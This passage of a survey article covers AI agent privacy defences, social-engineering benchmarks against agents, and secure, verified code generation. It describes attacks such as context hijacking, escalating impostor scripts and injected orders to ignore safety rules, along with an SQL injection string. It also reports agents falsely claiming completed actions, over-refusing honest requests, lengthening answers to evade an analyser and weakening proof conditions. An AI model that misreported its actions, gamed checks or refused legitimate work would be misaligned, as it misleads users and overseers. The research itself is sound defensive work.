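PrivacyFlow, the system Staab and colleagues built, turns these questions into a procedure that runs before the agent acts.

1. A triage step rates how sensitive each item is and looks for data that would leave the setting it came from.
2. A planner divides the request into steps. For each piece of data, it notes the origin, the purpose for which someone collected it, who would receive it now and what that person already knows.
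3. Another model instance works out what each recipient could infer by combining the new data with that knowledge.
4. A checker compares every flow, including the inferred facts, with the norms of the original setting.
5. A judge approves the plan, blocks it or asks the user. It can also send the plan back with a request to omit a detail, make it less precise or mask it.

The inference step is meant to catch leaks that a list of forbidden facts would miss. In one trial, a meeting agenda mentioned "remediation actions" and deviations from a procedure. It never mentioned a confidential audit, but the manager under review could deduce from those words that there was one.

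Staab and colleagues tested six models on 986 sequences of about six office tasks each. Without PrivacyFlow, between 68.1% and 89.5% of tasks were free of leaks, depending on the model, but only 13.0% to 52.9% of whole sequences were. Gemini 3.8 Flash did best on both measures. Its 52.9% is close to the 51% expected if each of six tasks independently had an 89.5% chance of being free of leaks.

PrivacyFlow removed 53% to 80% of the step-level failures and raised the share of clean sequences to between 58.8% and 81.7%. Gemini 3.8 Flash lost little usefulness, with its average task score falling from 0.970 to 0.942, but DeepSeek V3.2's score fell from 0.902 to 0.716. With PrivacyFlow, the Gemini model took 3.9 times as long and used 2.9 times as many tokens, the units of text that models process.

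Some models also left many decisions to the user. GPT-5.4 asked for a decision in 89.4% of steps, compared with 3.1% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. A language model played the user and mostly agreed, so the test gives little idea of how a busy client would respond.

In a sample of 200 steps that still leaked with PrivacyFlow, 90% of the failures began in triage or planning. If the planner treated a street address as necessary when a postcode would do, later checks seldom corrected the mistake. The software also doesn't force the agent that carries out the plan to follow it. PrivacyFlow improves the model's judgement but doesn't provide the kind of guarantee that labels can.

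### Giving the model less to leak

*AirGapAgent* (2024) limits what an agent can disclose to third parties by limiting what it reads. The system first selects the data the task requires, then gives only that data to the model that holds the conversation. The tests used context hijacking, an attack in which the third party invents a situation that would justify sharing more. This attack extracted 50% to 60% of the data from an ordinary agent. With AirGapAgent, all the models tested kept 94% to 98% of the private data from leaking.

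They became somewhat less helpful, because the selection sometimes left out data the task needed. Utility ranged from 65.5% for Gemini Pro to 89% for Gemini Ultra, which had an advantage because it had also supplied the labels for the test. For the tax assistant, this design would keep the doctor's letters out of any conversation about the filing, no matter what the caller said, but it would not protect the return. The model needs the return for the filing, so it would still have access to it when the impostor asked.

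### An impostor who keeps talking

*SEA* (He, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested agents against such a caller. GPT-5.4 plays the impostor, who can only send messages and follows a script of growing demands. One script starts with $50 for parking and works up to a $3,000 deposit for surgery. If the agent refuses, the impostor changes tactics, for example from urgency to emotional appeals. At the two easiest levels, the agent can call relatives, who truthfully deny the story. At the third, nobody can be reached, and at the hardest, accomplices answer and confirm the lie. An attack succeeds if the agent makes an unauthorised payment or gives away sensitive information.

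On the Chinese half of the 320 tasks, attacks succeeded against GPT-6 in 16.9% of cases and against Qwen3-8B, a small open model, in 84.3%. On the English half, where GPT-6 was not tested, success rates ranged from 38.8% to 94.4%. The agents rarely checked what the impostor told them. Among models without extra safety instructions, DeepSeek-v4 checked most often, verifying 31.6% of the claims it could have checked, but attacks on it still succeeded 75.0% of the time.

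Some agents falsely claimed to have taken precautions, such as calling the police. Claude Opus 4.6 made 195 false claims of completed actions in 160 Chinese tasks. Adding safety instructions reduced the attack success rate from 61.8% to 36.9% for GLM-5 and from 18.1% to 0.6% for GPT-5.4, but GLM-5's false claims rose from 187 to 221. When the impostor also inserted commands, such as an order to ignore the safety rules, 45.0% of attacks on GPT-5.4 succeeded despite the added instructions.

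*Multimodal-SEA* (He, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gave the impostor forged images, documents, videos and websites. Across seven newer models, the attack success rate ranged from 7.1% for Claude Opus 5 to 34.5% for GPT-5.6-Sol. In a separate comparison, forged material raised the success rate from 19.9% to 29.2%, even though the agents verified more claims (65.1% instead of 54.7%). In the Chinese tasks, safety rules in the prompt cut the success rate against GPT-5.6-Sol from 34.8% to 10.8%. However, the model also recognised fewer of the forgeries, so it had become more cautious but no better at judging evidence.

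That caution can also lead agents to refuse honest people. When the researchers gave the agents 84 legitimate requests, Claude Opus 5, which had resisted the impostors best, wrongly refused 32.1% of them.

In both benchmarks a language model plays the impostor, and human fraudsters might do better or worse. *The Anatomy of Conversational Scams* (2026) analyses 18,648 simulated conversations between a scammer model and a victim model, and reports that they follow the patterns known from human scams. That makes the simulations plausible, but their success rates might not hold for people.

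### Training on cases and on attacks

Training might lead a model to apply disclosure norms without being reminded of them in every prompt. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) describes a method, also published by Lan et al. (2025), that combines prompting with training. A structured prompt has the model reason about whether each disclosure fits its context before it answers. Reinforcement learning on a set of invented cases then strengthens that reasoning. The evaluation uses existing benchmarks derived from human feedback, which matters because a model trained on invented cases might learn only patterns specific to whatever generated them.

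The reward in such training has to count missing information as well as leaks, or a model could earn full marks by saying nothing. META-SEA, the training method that He and colleagues built on the SEA benchmark, is exposed to this problem. An attacker model invents new scams and revises its own instructions according to what worked, while reinforcement learning updates the defending agent. At each turn *t*, the defender receives

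$$r_t=\sum_i r_{\text{tool}}(a_i)+r_{\text{resist}},$$

where *r*_tool is positive for tool calls that check a claim and negative for dangerous ones such as transfers or access to passwords, and *r*_resist is a bonus for withstanding pressure. At the end of the conversation, it receives a further 1 if the attack failed and loses 0.5 if it succeeded.

Training Qwen3-8B this way reduced the success rate of attacks on the Chinese tasks from 84.3% to 38.8%, and the average loss per task from ¥3,536 to ¥562. The share of claims the model verified rose from 9.9% to 24.7%, and its false claims to have taken an action fell from 120 to 37. The training helped less against attacks that also contained inserted commands, whose success rate fell from 86.2% to 51.3%. After ordinary fine-tuning on the model's own best-rewarded responses, 56.3% of the standard attacks still succeeded.

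The evaluation tasks were not in the training set, but they came from the same simulated environment and were all attacks. An agent that refused every payment would score perfectly, and training would reinforce that behavior. To show that the agent had learned to distinguish the accountant from the impostor, both training and testing would have to include requests from honest people.

### Talking to scammers on purpose

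Scambaiting means keeping a fraudster busy with a conversation that leads nowhere. Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy Preserving Real-Time Scam Detection and Conversational Scambaiting*, built a system that does this on a user's behalf. It gives each incoming conversation a scam score and, if the score passes a threshold and the user agrees, takes over the replies. For each of the scammer's messages, it generates five candidate replies and rates every candidate *g* by

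$$f(g)=\alpha\log\big(1+E(g)\big)-\gamma\,H(g)^2,\qquad f(g)=-\infty\ \text{ if } H(g)>\delta.$$

*E* estimates how likely the reply is to keep the scammer talking, and *H* estimates the harm it could do, mainly by revealing personal data. Both range from 0 to 1. The weights α and γ set the balance between them. The system discards any reply whose *H* is above the threshold δ, however engaging the reply is.

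Suppose the impostor asks for the client's account number, both weights are 1, and δ is 0.4. The scores below are invented for illustration.

| Candidate reply | *E* | *H* | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| gives the account number | 0.9 | 0.9 | discarded |
| asks which account the form is for | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.55 |
| says the client is busy today | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.18 |

The system sends the question about the form. It needs the threshold because the formula alone lets high engagement offset harm. Without the threshold, a reply with *E* = 0.9 and *H* = 0.6 would score 0.28, higher than the harmless excuse.

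But the penalty and the threshold both depend on *H*. If the first reply spells out the account number in words and the scoring model mistakenly rates its harm at 0.2, the reply passes the threshold and gets the highest score, 0.60. The formula also scores each reply separately, so it would miss an account number given out a few digits at a time.

A language model produces the harm scores. Hossain and colleagues had no human-labelled examples to check them against, and instead looked at the average score for each type of data. Social security, card and bank details mostly scored between 0.8 and 1.0, and the names of US states between 0.4 and 0.6. That ordering is sensible, but it does not show how often the model misses a disclosure in an actual reply.

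The reported results do not make clear whether the system's risk threshold is a hard limit. In one test, the researchers discarded replies with a risk above 0.4. In another, on longer conversations, the system stayed within its threshold for about nine turns when it used MD-Judge, a content-moderation model. The average privacy risk in those conversations was 0.57, and with a different moderation model it was 0.81. Either the threshold was much higher in that test or it applied to a different score. The system also adapts the threshold so that at least one reply always survives. If it does this by raising the threshold when all five candidates look risky, the threshold is not a hard limit.

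As a more direct measure, three annotators examined replies from 100 conversations and rated 96% of MD-Judge's as safe. Even with a 4% failure rate, the chance of at least one unsafe reply grows over nine replies.

The system can also mistake a legitimate caller for a scammer. On four sets of mostly synthetic conversations, MD-Judge flagged between 0% and 31.5% of the legitimate ones as scams. The accountant could then spend the week before the deadline answering a system designed to waste callers' time. Leaks are simpler to prevent. Stalling a scammer does not require the client's real account number, so the number can be withheld from the model that writes the replies.

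## How can "write secure code" be turned into something that can be checked?

Withholding data does little to make a coding agent safe, because the danger is in the program it writes. But code has an advantage over conversation because developers can read, run and analyse it before any attacker reaches it. "Write secure code" might therefore become a condition that a machine can check.

### From one flaw to a rule

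Suppose the agent writes the customer lookup in Python and builds the query by joining strings:

```python
def lookup(db, name):
    query = "SELECT * FROM customers WHERE name = '" + name + "'"
    return db.execute(query).fetchall()
```

With the input `x' OR '1'='1`, which returns every customer, the database receives:

```sql
SELECT * FROM customers WHERE name = 'x' OR '1'='1'
```

An honest visitor can break the function too. The apostrophe in O'Brien ends the name after the O, and the database rejects the rest as a syntax error. The safe version puts a placeholder in the query and passes the name separately:

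```python
def lookup(db, name):
    query = "SELECT * FROM customers WHERE name = ?"
    return db.execute(query, (name,)).fetchall()
```

The malicious input now matches no customer, and O'Brien's name works.

The lesson generalises to a rule about sources and sinks. A source is a place where outside text enters the program, such as a web form. A sink is an operation that such text could subvert, such as the query text given to `execute`. The rule is that no text from a source may reach a sink. A tool can check this with taint tracking, the method used above to follow secrets, by marking the visitor's text:

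$$\text{marked}(a+b)=\text{marked}(a)\vee\text{marked}(b).$$

In the unsafe version, the name is marked, so the joined string is marked too, and the tool reports the call. In the safe version, the query text contains only what the programmer typed, and the marked name is passed as a parameter, which is not a sink.

The method doesn't track how data affects a program's decisions, but this usually matters less here than with secrets. For example, a visitor's input may determine which of two fixed queries runs, which is normally harmless because the programmer wrote both.

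Still, the rule only approximates the requirement that no visitor can change the structure of the query. If visitors may choose which column to sort by, the program has to put the column's name into the query text, since placeholders stand only for values. This is safe if the program first checks the choice against a fixed list, but a simple tool will report it anyway. The tool can also miss real attacks if it doesn't count the database as a source of untrusted input. For example, a visitor might save a malicious string as a profile name, and another part of the program might later read it from the database and paste it into a query.

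### A requirement nobody wrote down

Now suppose the agent adds an endpoint that shows one customer's record:

```python
@app.get("/customers/<int:customer_id>")
def show_customer(customer_id):
    query = "SELECT * FROM customers WHERE id = ?"
    return db.execute(query, (customer_id,)).fetchone()
```

The query is parameterised, so the code passes the source-to-sink rule. But customer 17 can read someone else's record by changing the 17 in the web address to 18. The flaw is a missing check on whether the caller may see the record, not a mistake in any existing line. The agent left the check out because nobody had asked for it.

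Barke and Murali list a rule of the missing kind, that a system must authenticate the corresponding customer before it retrieves an order. In the temporal logic used above for privacy norms, a version for the endpoint is

$$\square\,\forall u,r:\ \mathrm{return}(u,r)\rightarrow \blacklozenge\,\mathrm{confirmed\_may\_view}(u,r).$$

Before the service returns record *r* to user *u*, it must confirm that *u* may view *r*. Requiring only a login would not be enough, because customer 17 has logged in. The formula does not specify who may view which records. Staff might be allowed to see every record, or only those of their own branch. An analyser can't recover this policy from the code, because the code doesn't contain it.

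Security engineers collect recurring mistakes in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue maintained by MITRE, a US non-profit organisation. SQL injection is CWE-89 and missing authorisation is CWE-862. *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model* (Wu, Du and colleagues, 2026) counts code as secure if it contains no known exploit pattern from the CWE categories. Shared category names let researchers compare results, but the catalogue doesn't specify what a particular program should do. A reviewer can use CWE-862 as a reminder to look for a missing authorisation check, but still has to find out who should have access.

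### What no analyser can do

Even when a requirement is fully stated, no tool can correctly decide for every program whether it meets the requirement, if the requirement concerns what programs do rather than how their text looks. This follows from Rice's theorem, which Henry Rice published in 1953 and which applies to any such requirement that some programs meet and others don't.

SQL injection shows why no checker can be perfect. Suppose a program *P* never touches a database, and a new program runs *P* and then an unsafe database lookup. A visitor can exploit the new program only if *P* finishes, since otherwise it never reaches the lookup. A perfect injection detector could therefore determine whether any given program finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do that.

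Real computers have finite memory, so in theory a tool could examine every state a program can reach. Donaldson (2026), in *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back*, explains that this seldom helps because the number of states typically grows exponentially with the number of components. An automatic analyser that always gives a verdict must therefore miss some flaws, raise some false alarms, or accept only programs written in a restricted language. Analysers that discard some of a program's detail can avoid missing flaws, but may report flaws the real program doesn't have, as in the sort column example.

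The theorem does not rule out correct answers about particular programs, such as the parameterised lookup, which is easy to recognise as safe. Unlike an analyser, an agent that writes code can discard a program it can't show to be safe and write a simpler one.

### Four ways to judge a program

Checking still requires a way to judge each program, which researchers call an oracle. One kind is a static analyser, which examines code without running it. GitHub's CodeQL, for example, stores a program's structure in a database and runs queries over it, such as whether data can flow from a given source to a given sink. It can cover paths that no test takes, but it finds only problems that someone has written a query for. Wu and colleagues add that such tools support a fixed set of weaknesses and languages, and that many need code that compiles, which a single generated function often doesn't.

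If developers train a model against an analyser, the model may learn to avoid the analyser's flags instead of writing secure code. In *Secure and Useful Models are Reasonable*, Naik, Xie and colleagues used verdicts from Amazon's CodeGuru analyser as part of a training reward. Their model began writing much longer answers, which tended to draw fewer flags, so they added a penalty for answers of more than 800 tokens.

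A test can instead attack the program. It enters `x' OR '1'='1` and checks whether the program returns more than one customer's record. If it does, the result is not a false alarm. If it doesn't, the test has shown only that this particular attack fails. Fuzzing extends this by trying large numbers of random inputs. Donaldson, who worked mainly on mathematical verification for twelve years before turning to fuzzing, found that fuzzing works readily on programs with millions of lines and finds bugs that developers then fix, but provides no guarantees. A tester also needs to recognise a failure. A crash is obvious, but a page showing customer 18's record looks normal unless the tester knows that customer 17 requested it and shouldn't have received it.

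A language model can also review code. Wu and colleagues tested several models on four collections of vulnerable and harmless code. On average, GPT-4.1 found 76% of the vulnerable samples, and 59% of the samples it flagged were vulnerable. Gemini 2.5 Flash found 88%, but only 52% of its flags were correct. Both models date from 2025, so current ones may do much better. A reviewing model might notice that an endpoint called `show_customer` has no access check, which a fixed pattern would miss. But its verdict is still a judgement, and an attacker could try to influence it by putting instructions in the code's comments.

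A machine-checked proof can show that a program meets a written specification for every input, provided that the checker works and the proof's assumptions about the outside world hold. Donaldson notes that the guarantee is also lost if a verified language's compiler silently produces wrong code.

| Oracle | What a failure establishes | What a pass establishes | Missing access check |
|---|---|---|---|
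| Static analysis | a suspicious pattern, possibly harmless | the tool recognised none of its patterns | found only if someone supplies a rule |
| Exploit test | a working attack | the attacks tried did not work | found if the tester tries another customer's number and knows it is forbidden |
| Model as reviewer | a judgement that may be wrong | a judgement that may be wrong | may be guessed from names and comments |
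| Machine-checked proof | a flaw, or a proof nobody has found yet | the specification holds for every input, under the stated assumptions | found only if the specification covers it |

### Making the flaw impossible to write

Developers can restrict what the agent is able to write instead of judging finished programs. Memory-safe languages do this for a large family of flaws. In C, a program can write past the end of an array and overwrite other data, which attackers often exploit. Rust checks array accesses, and its compiler rejects programs in which one part could change data while another is using it. The compiler also rejects some harmless programs. Rust programmers can lift some of the restrictions in blocks marked `unsafe`, so reviewers know where to look. None of this prevents SQL injection, because a name pasted into a query can change what the query does without violating memory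 safety.

A suitable type can prevent it. Since version 3.11, Python has had a type called `LiteralString`, meaning text that comes from the program's own source code. Suppose a database library declares its function like this:

```python
def execute(query: LiteralString, params: tuple): ...
```

A type checker then accepts the version with the placeholder and rejects the one that adds `name`, because a visitor's input is an ordinary string. Joining two literal strings gives another literal string, so programmers can still build long queries from pieces. They can also handle the sort column by using the visitor's choice to select one of several literal fragments. But Python doesn't enforce these types when it runs a program, so the protection works only if somebody runs the checker and the agent doesn't switch it off for a line that is hard to fix.

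#### Checking each token

A type checker normally sees a program only once it is finished. Constrained decoding applies the rules while a language model is still writing. Mündler, He and colleagues (2025), in *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models*, do this for TypeScript, a language for web programming. Let *L* be the set of well-typed programs. The set of acceptable beginnings is

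$$L^{p}=\{\,s \mid \text{there is an } s' \text{ such that } ss'\in L\,\}.$$

When the model proposes its next token, the software checks whether the program so far, with that token added, belongs to *L*ᵖ. If it doesn't, the software sets the token's probability to zero and the model draws another.

In one example, the model has written `parseInt(num`, where `num` is a number, but `parseInt` requires text. Adding `, 10)` would be grammatical but cause a type error, so the software blocks it but allows `.toString()`, which turns the number into text. To find such continuations, the software searches a graph whose points are types and whose links are operations that lead from one type to another.

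Mündler and colleagues report that the method more than halved compilation errors when models wrote new programs or translated existing ones, and that it raised the number of working programs by 3.5% to 5.5%. Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues (2026) retested it on the same six open models in *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* and found that it reduced the number of working programs. On one benchmark, Qwen 2.5 32B solved 82.3% of problems without the constraint and 72.3% with it.

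They blame gaps in the checker, which does not support features such as imports and user-defined types. When a model starts to use one of these, the software blocks the valid code and steers the model towards text it would rarely write, where it often runs out of time or tokens. Constraining helped when the checker was complete, though that checker covered only grammar. The gain was up to 54% for a model with 2 billion parameters but only 2.5% for one with 32 billion, so stronger models may have little to gain from this kind of constraint.

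A well-typed program can still be insecure. With an ordinary database library, both versions of the lookup are well-typed, so the decoder would allow either. It could block the unsafe version only if the library required a type like `LiteralString`. Fu et al. (2024) built CodeGuard+, a benchmark that tests whether generated code is both secure and functionally correct. They also constrained decoding more directly, by listing phrases that the code must contain or avoid. Such a list can require a placeholder, but the model might still paste a second input into the same query.

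Generating code from left to right also makes it harder to secure, because the correct fix can depend on code that comes later. Partly for this reason, Naik and colleagues had a second model read the whole program and then rewrite it.

### Code that comes with a proof

The most ambitious approach is to have the model write a proof along with the code. *AlgoVeri* (2026) describes a verified program as having three parts: an implementation, a specification and the material that proves that they agree. In Dafny, a programming language designed for verification, all three appear in one file. This small method adds up the first *n* odd numbers:

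```dafny
method SumOdd(n: nat) returns (s: nat)
  ensures s == n * n
{
  s := 0;
  var i := 0;
  while i < n
    invariant i <= n && s == i * i
  {
    s := s + 2 * i + 1;
    i := i + 1;
  }
}
```

The `ensures` line specifies that the result must equal *n*². The `invariant` line is part of the proof and must hold before and after every pass through the loop. It holds at the start, where both sides are 0. Each pass adds 2*i* + 1, and *i*² + 2*i* + 1 = (*i* + 1)², so the invariant still holds. When the loop ends, *i* equals *n*, so the result is *n*². Dafny passes these steps to an automatic solver. Verus does much the same for Rust. Lean instead relies on explicit proofs, and a small program called the kernel checks them.

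For the customer lookup, a specification might be

$$r\in\text{result}\ \Leftrightarrow\ r\in\text{customers}\ \wedge\ r.\text{name}=\text{name}\ \wedge\ \text{MayView}(\text{caller},r).$$

The unsafe version can't satisfy this, because for at least one input it returns customers with other names. The endpoint without an access check would fail a similar specification. But the proof needs a formal description of how the database responds to queries, and someone has to define MayView.

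Such proofs used to take a huge amount of work. Donaldson gives the example of seL4, an operating-system kernel with 8,700 lines of C and about 165,000 lines of proof, where adding one feature took about a person-year of re-verification. Language models reduce this work because nobody has to trust the proofs they write. The checker rejects any that are wrong, however many a model proposes.

#### Recent results

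*AxDafny* (Breen, Letson and colleagues, June 2026) describes an agent that revises its work in response to Dafny's error messages. On DafnyBench, where the code and specification are given and the agent has to restore missing proof hints, it succeeded on 92.7% of 782 programs. The best single model in an earlier re-evaluation reached about 89%, according to *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026). On 250 competition problems where the specification was given but the agent had to write the code as well, it succeeded on 56.4% overall and 28% of the hard ones.

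Progress since then has been fast. VeriContest is a benchmark of about a thousand competition problems in Rust, each with a specification reviewed by experts. When it appeared in May 2026, the best model, GPT-5.5, proved 13.95% of the given programs correct at the first attempt. In October, Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues reported proofs for all of them in *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (2026). They translated the programs and specifications into Lean, which gave 1,325 theorems, and Claude Opus 5.5 proved every one in about 35 hours. The median proof took 3.4 minutes and cost $1.20.

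The two results come from different models working under different rules. Opus could submit up to 40 versions of each proof, and GPT-5.5 only one. Serbanuta and colleagues therefore also ran the benchmark's own Verus task on the 50 problems with the longest reference proofs. Opus 5.5 proved 18 on the first attempt and 49 within the ten allowed. So feedback from the checker accounts for much of the success, although the Verus proofs had been public for months and Opus may have seen them.

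Other code is still difficult to verify. In *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification*, Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues (2026) describe a system that used Anthropic's Fable 5 to settle all 189 tasks of VERINA, another benchmark, and 597 of 600 in a third. They also built a harder test from Rust programs translated automatically into Lean, where proofs must also handle details such as numbers that overflow. The system proved 52.7% of 2,000 statements, with 30 minutes for each. It proved 84.1% of statements about edge cases but only 31.0% of explicit contracts, which are closest to a full specification. A language model wrote the statements, so some of the unproved ones may be false.

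### Verified, but against what?

A proof shows only that a program meets its specification, so it is of little use if the specification is too weak. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a function that should return the largest number in a list, but whose specification requires only that the result be at least zero. The verifier accepts a program that always returns 0, even though the correct answer for the list 5, 3, 7 is 7.

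They also reran a published method for generating Dafny code, using Claude Opus 4.7. On simple programming tasks, Dafny accepted 99.1% of the programs, but 94.7% of those had no `ensures` line. Dafny had checked that these programs were well formed and would finish, but hadn't checked any general statement about their results. The method's prompt contained an example with no `ensures` line, so the finding shows how little "verified" can mean more than it shows what the model can do. Only 1.9% of the accepted programs referred to a separately written specification, though a program can also state a useful condition directly in its `ensures` line.

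In Vempaty and colleagues' own system, every verified component must refer to such a specification. Still, 11.5% of the fully verified programs on one Rust benchmark and 14.8% on VeriContest failed hidden tests. Weak specifications are a likely cause, though errors in translation or in the tests could also explain some failures. Of 1,316 VeriContest programs that were verified and passed the tests, only 535 also passed the benchmark's full set of checks, which include whether the specification accepts right answers and rejects wrong ones.

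Human experts overlook weak specifications too. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) describes one that GPT-4 wrote for a function that returns the elements two lists share. It required every element of the result to occur in both lists, with no repetitions. Expert reviewers labelled it "strong", but an empty result always satisfies it. The specification used a one-way implication (⇒) where it needed "if and only if" (⇔). If the developer made the same mistake in the lookup's specification, a function that never finds anyone would be provably correct.

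An automated check caught this slip by altering the correct outputs of test cases and seeing whether the specification still accepted them. Provers can detect a different kind of error, where the code contradicts the specification. Ganguly and colleagues' system disproved nine of the 600 statements in one benchmark. They also cite results from the company Harmonic, in which a prover settled 183 of VERINA's 189 tasks but proved only 160, so it must have disproved the other 23 as stated. Provers can't detect a weak specification this way because the code satisfies it.

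Specifications can also omit a requirement. Breen and colleagues' agent produced verified programs for 75 of 100 easy problems, but only 32 passed the original tests. The rest ran out of time or memory, which the specifications didn't limit, but gave no wrong answers. In a public web service, uncontrolled resource use is a security flaw (CWE-400) because an attacker could stop the service with a few slow requests.

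An agent that needs to get a proof accepted may also change what it has to prove. Breen and colleagues guard against this by requiring every original condition to remain in the file and by rejecting commands such as `assume`, which makes Dafny accept a statement without proof. A second model then checks for subtler tricks, such as redefining a condition so that it is always true.

### Does the difficulty move to the specification?

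If proofs cost a dollar, deciding what to prove may now be the hard part. Donaldson warns that a proof checker cannot catch a mistake in the specification, so people need to review and test specifications more carefully than ever. Lahiri calls validating specifications the central bottleneck, because only the user knows whether one is right.

The benchmark figures don't clearly show that specifications are now harder for models to write than proofs. In May 2026, GPT-5.5 wrote acceptable specifications for 48.3% of VeriContest problems and proofs for 13.95%, so proving was then the harder task. Models have since proved everything in the benchmark, but with many attempts and a checker's feedback, and nobody has published a specification score under similar conditions. Many benchmarks also supply the specification rather than asking the model to write it, as a comparison in *P³* (2026) shows.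 According to *AutoSpec* (2026), benchmarks seldom test agents on real-world programs translated mechanically into a verification language. Proofs may therefore be easy to produce mainly for short, self-contained programs.

Models can also help with specifications. *Specula* (2026) presents agents that write formal specifications for system software and check them without human help. But an agent that works from existing code could easily reproduce the code's omissions. For example, a specification drawn from the endpoint above might also lack an access rule. A specification written independently of the code is more likely to reveal the gap. *Escaping the Quicksand* (2026) argues that writing a rigorous specification forces the author to consider every case and tends to expose open questions about what the program should do.

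Some security requirements are harder to specify than others. The rule against SQL injection is the same for nearly every web service, so experts can write it once and build it into a type or an analyser that every agent can use. Much the same is true of memory safety. But MayView is different for every business, and making proofs easier to produce doesn't help define it.

Asking the user well-chosen questions can help obtain such requirements. TiCoder, a system Lahiri describes, generates several candidate programs, looks for inputs that give different outputs, and asks the user which output is right. In a study with 15 professional developers, the share of AI-written code they judged correctly rose from 40% to 84%. For the endpoint, the ideal question would be whether customer 17 may see record 18. But TiCoder would ask it only if some candidates returned the record and others did not.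 If every candidate left out the access check, they would all return the record, and TiCoder would not ask the question.

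## How often do models write vulnerable code, and what lowers the rate?

Researchers began counting flaws in machine-written code soon after GitHub released Copilot, a programming assistant, in 2021. In *Asleep at the Keyboard?*, Pearce et al. (2021) gave Copilot 89 tasks in which a known weakness, such as SQL injection, could easily arise. They checked the 1,689 programs it wrote, mostly with the analyser CodeQL, and found about 40% of them vulnerable. They chose risky tasks, so this figure does not estimate the rate in everyday code. They also did not test whether the programs worked. A program that does nothing can pass a security check, so later benchmarks score function and security together.

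### Web applications

*BaxBench* (2025) contains 392 tasks in which a model writes the server side of a small web application. The tasks combine 28 scenarios with 14 programming frameworks in six languages. Test software starts each application, sends it ordinary requests and then attacks it. One scenario is a calculator, which should return 5 for 3 + 4 − 2. An attacker might send it a command instead of a sum, or a number so large that computing it would exhaust the server.

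In the original results, the best model, OpenAI's o1, wrote working programs for about 60% of the tasks. On average, attacks succeeded against around half of the working programs. Newer models do better. *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (Farinha, 2026) cites leaderboard figures for Claude Opus 4.5, a late-2025 model, which wrote working programs for 86% of the tasks. For 56% of the tasks, its programs both worked and withstood the attacks, so about 35% of its working programs were still exploitable.

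A pass rules out only a few attacks, because each scenario has one to four security tests. A failure may have little to do with programming skill. *SecPI* (2026) reports very low scores for some reasoning models and suggests that the benchmark's unusual format may be the cause, since the model gets a formal description of the application and a single attempt. Its researchers had to train their models on 6,776 tasks in the same format before they could measure security.

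### Changes to real projects

Most professional programming involves changing existing software. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces SusVibes, a benchmark of 186 such changes. "Vibe coding" means describing a program in ordinary language and accepting the result with little review.

Each task starts from a real security fix in an open-source Python project, and the projects average 236,000 lines. Zhao and colleagues went back to the version before the fix, deleted the flawed feature and had a language model write a request for it that doesn't mention security. The agent under test then has to write the feature. The project's existing tests check whether it works, and the tests that came with the fix check whether the old flaw has returned. The researchers kept a task only if the flawed version passed the functional tests and failed the security tests, and the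 fixed version passed both. They also revised security tests that would have rejected a different but equally secure solution.

Claude 4 Sonnet, running in the SWE-agent framework, solved the most tasks of any agent. It wrote working code for 57.0% of the tasks, but code that was both working and secure for only 11.8%. One task was to write a password check for Django, a popular web framework. The agent's function returned immediately when an account had no usable password. The secure version performs a dummy check first, so that every response takes about the same time. Without that delay, an attacker can learn from response times which usernames exist. Functional tests that check only the function's output will not detect this flaw.

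SusVibes includes only features that a human programmer once implemented with a vulnerability. Its results therefore show how agents handle features that people got wrong, and are not evidence that agents write less secure code than people.

#### The standing in 2026

Endor Labs, a company that sells security tools for coding agents, tests new models on an extended version with 200 tasks. The first three rows below come from its *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark*, and the others come from two posts by Compagna (2026), *Fable 5.1 takes the top spot* and *GPT-6 Astra on Codex*. The last two columns are calculated from the two before them.

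| Agent software and model | Tested in 2026 | Working | Working and secure | Working but insecure | Secure among working |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent, Claude Sonnet 4 | February | 55.3% | 7.8% | 47.5% | 14% |
| Cursor, Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 84.9% | 11.2% | 73.7% | 13% |
| Cursor, GPT-5.5 | April | 84.9% | 24.0% | 60.9% | 28% |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 5 | by September | 73.7% | 32.4% | 41.3% | 44% |
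| Codex, GPT-6 Astra | September | 82.1% | 34.1% | 48.0% | 42% |
| Claude Code, Fable 5.1 | September | 87.2% | 37.4% | 49.8% | 43% |

The share of tasks with a working and secure solution has risen almost fivefold, while failed attempts have fallen sharply. But in half of the tasks, Fable 5.1 still wrote code that passed the functional tests and contained the old flaw, slightly more often than Claude Sonnet 4 did. A developer who checks only whether the code works would therefore accept about as many flawed features as before.

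Endor Labs has a commercial interest in low security scores, and its rules are somewhat stricter than the original ones. Claude Sonnet 4 in SWE-agent scored 11.8% in Zhao and colleagues' evaluation and 7.8% in Endor Labs'. Some of this strictness is necessary because the fixes are public and a model may have read them in training. Endor Labs' *Recall, not reasoning* reports that remembered solutions had inflated some earlier scores. The company now has a language model examine suspicious runs, and it discounts solutions that an agent recalled or copied. This lowered Opus 5's score from 46.4% to 32.4% and Fable 5.1's from 41.3% to 37.4%, which put Fable 5.1 ahead. GPT-6 Astra's score did not fall.

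The software used to run the model also affects how often it writes secure code. Compagna (2026) reports in *Claude Fable 5, take two* that Fable 5.0 produced working and secure code for 19.6% of tasks in Claude Code and 29% in Cursor. Frequent timeouts in Claude Code probably explain some of the gap.

One task that only Fable 5.1 solved resembles the customer record endpoint with the missing access check. The task was to make Home Assistant, a program for controlling household devices, serve its error log at a web address. The original version served the log as a plain file, which anyone on the network could read without logging in. Fable 5.1 read the project's file-serving code before writing anything, noticed that such files bypass the login check, and made the log require a login. Nobody had written down who should have access, but the agent could infer a rule from the surrounding code.

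### Secure among working programs, or among all attempts

Suppose two agents attempt 100 tasks each. Agent X writes 80 working programs, 40 of them secure, and Agent Y writes 40 working programs, 30 of them secure. Y looks better if only working programs are counted (75% secure against 50% for X), but X looks better if all attempts are counted (40% both working and secure against 30% for Y).

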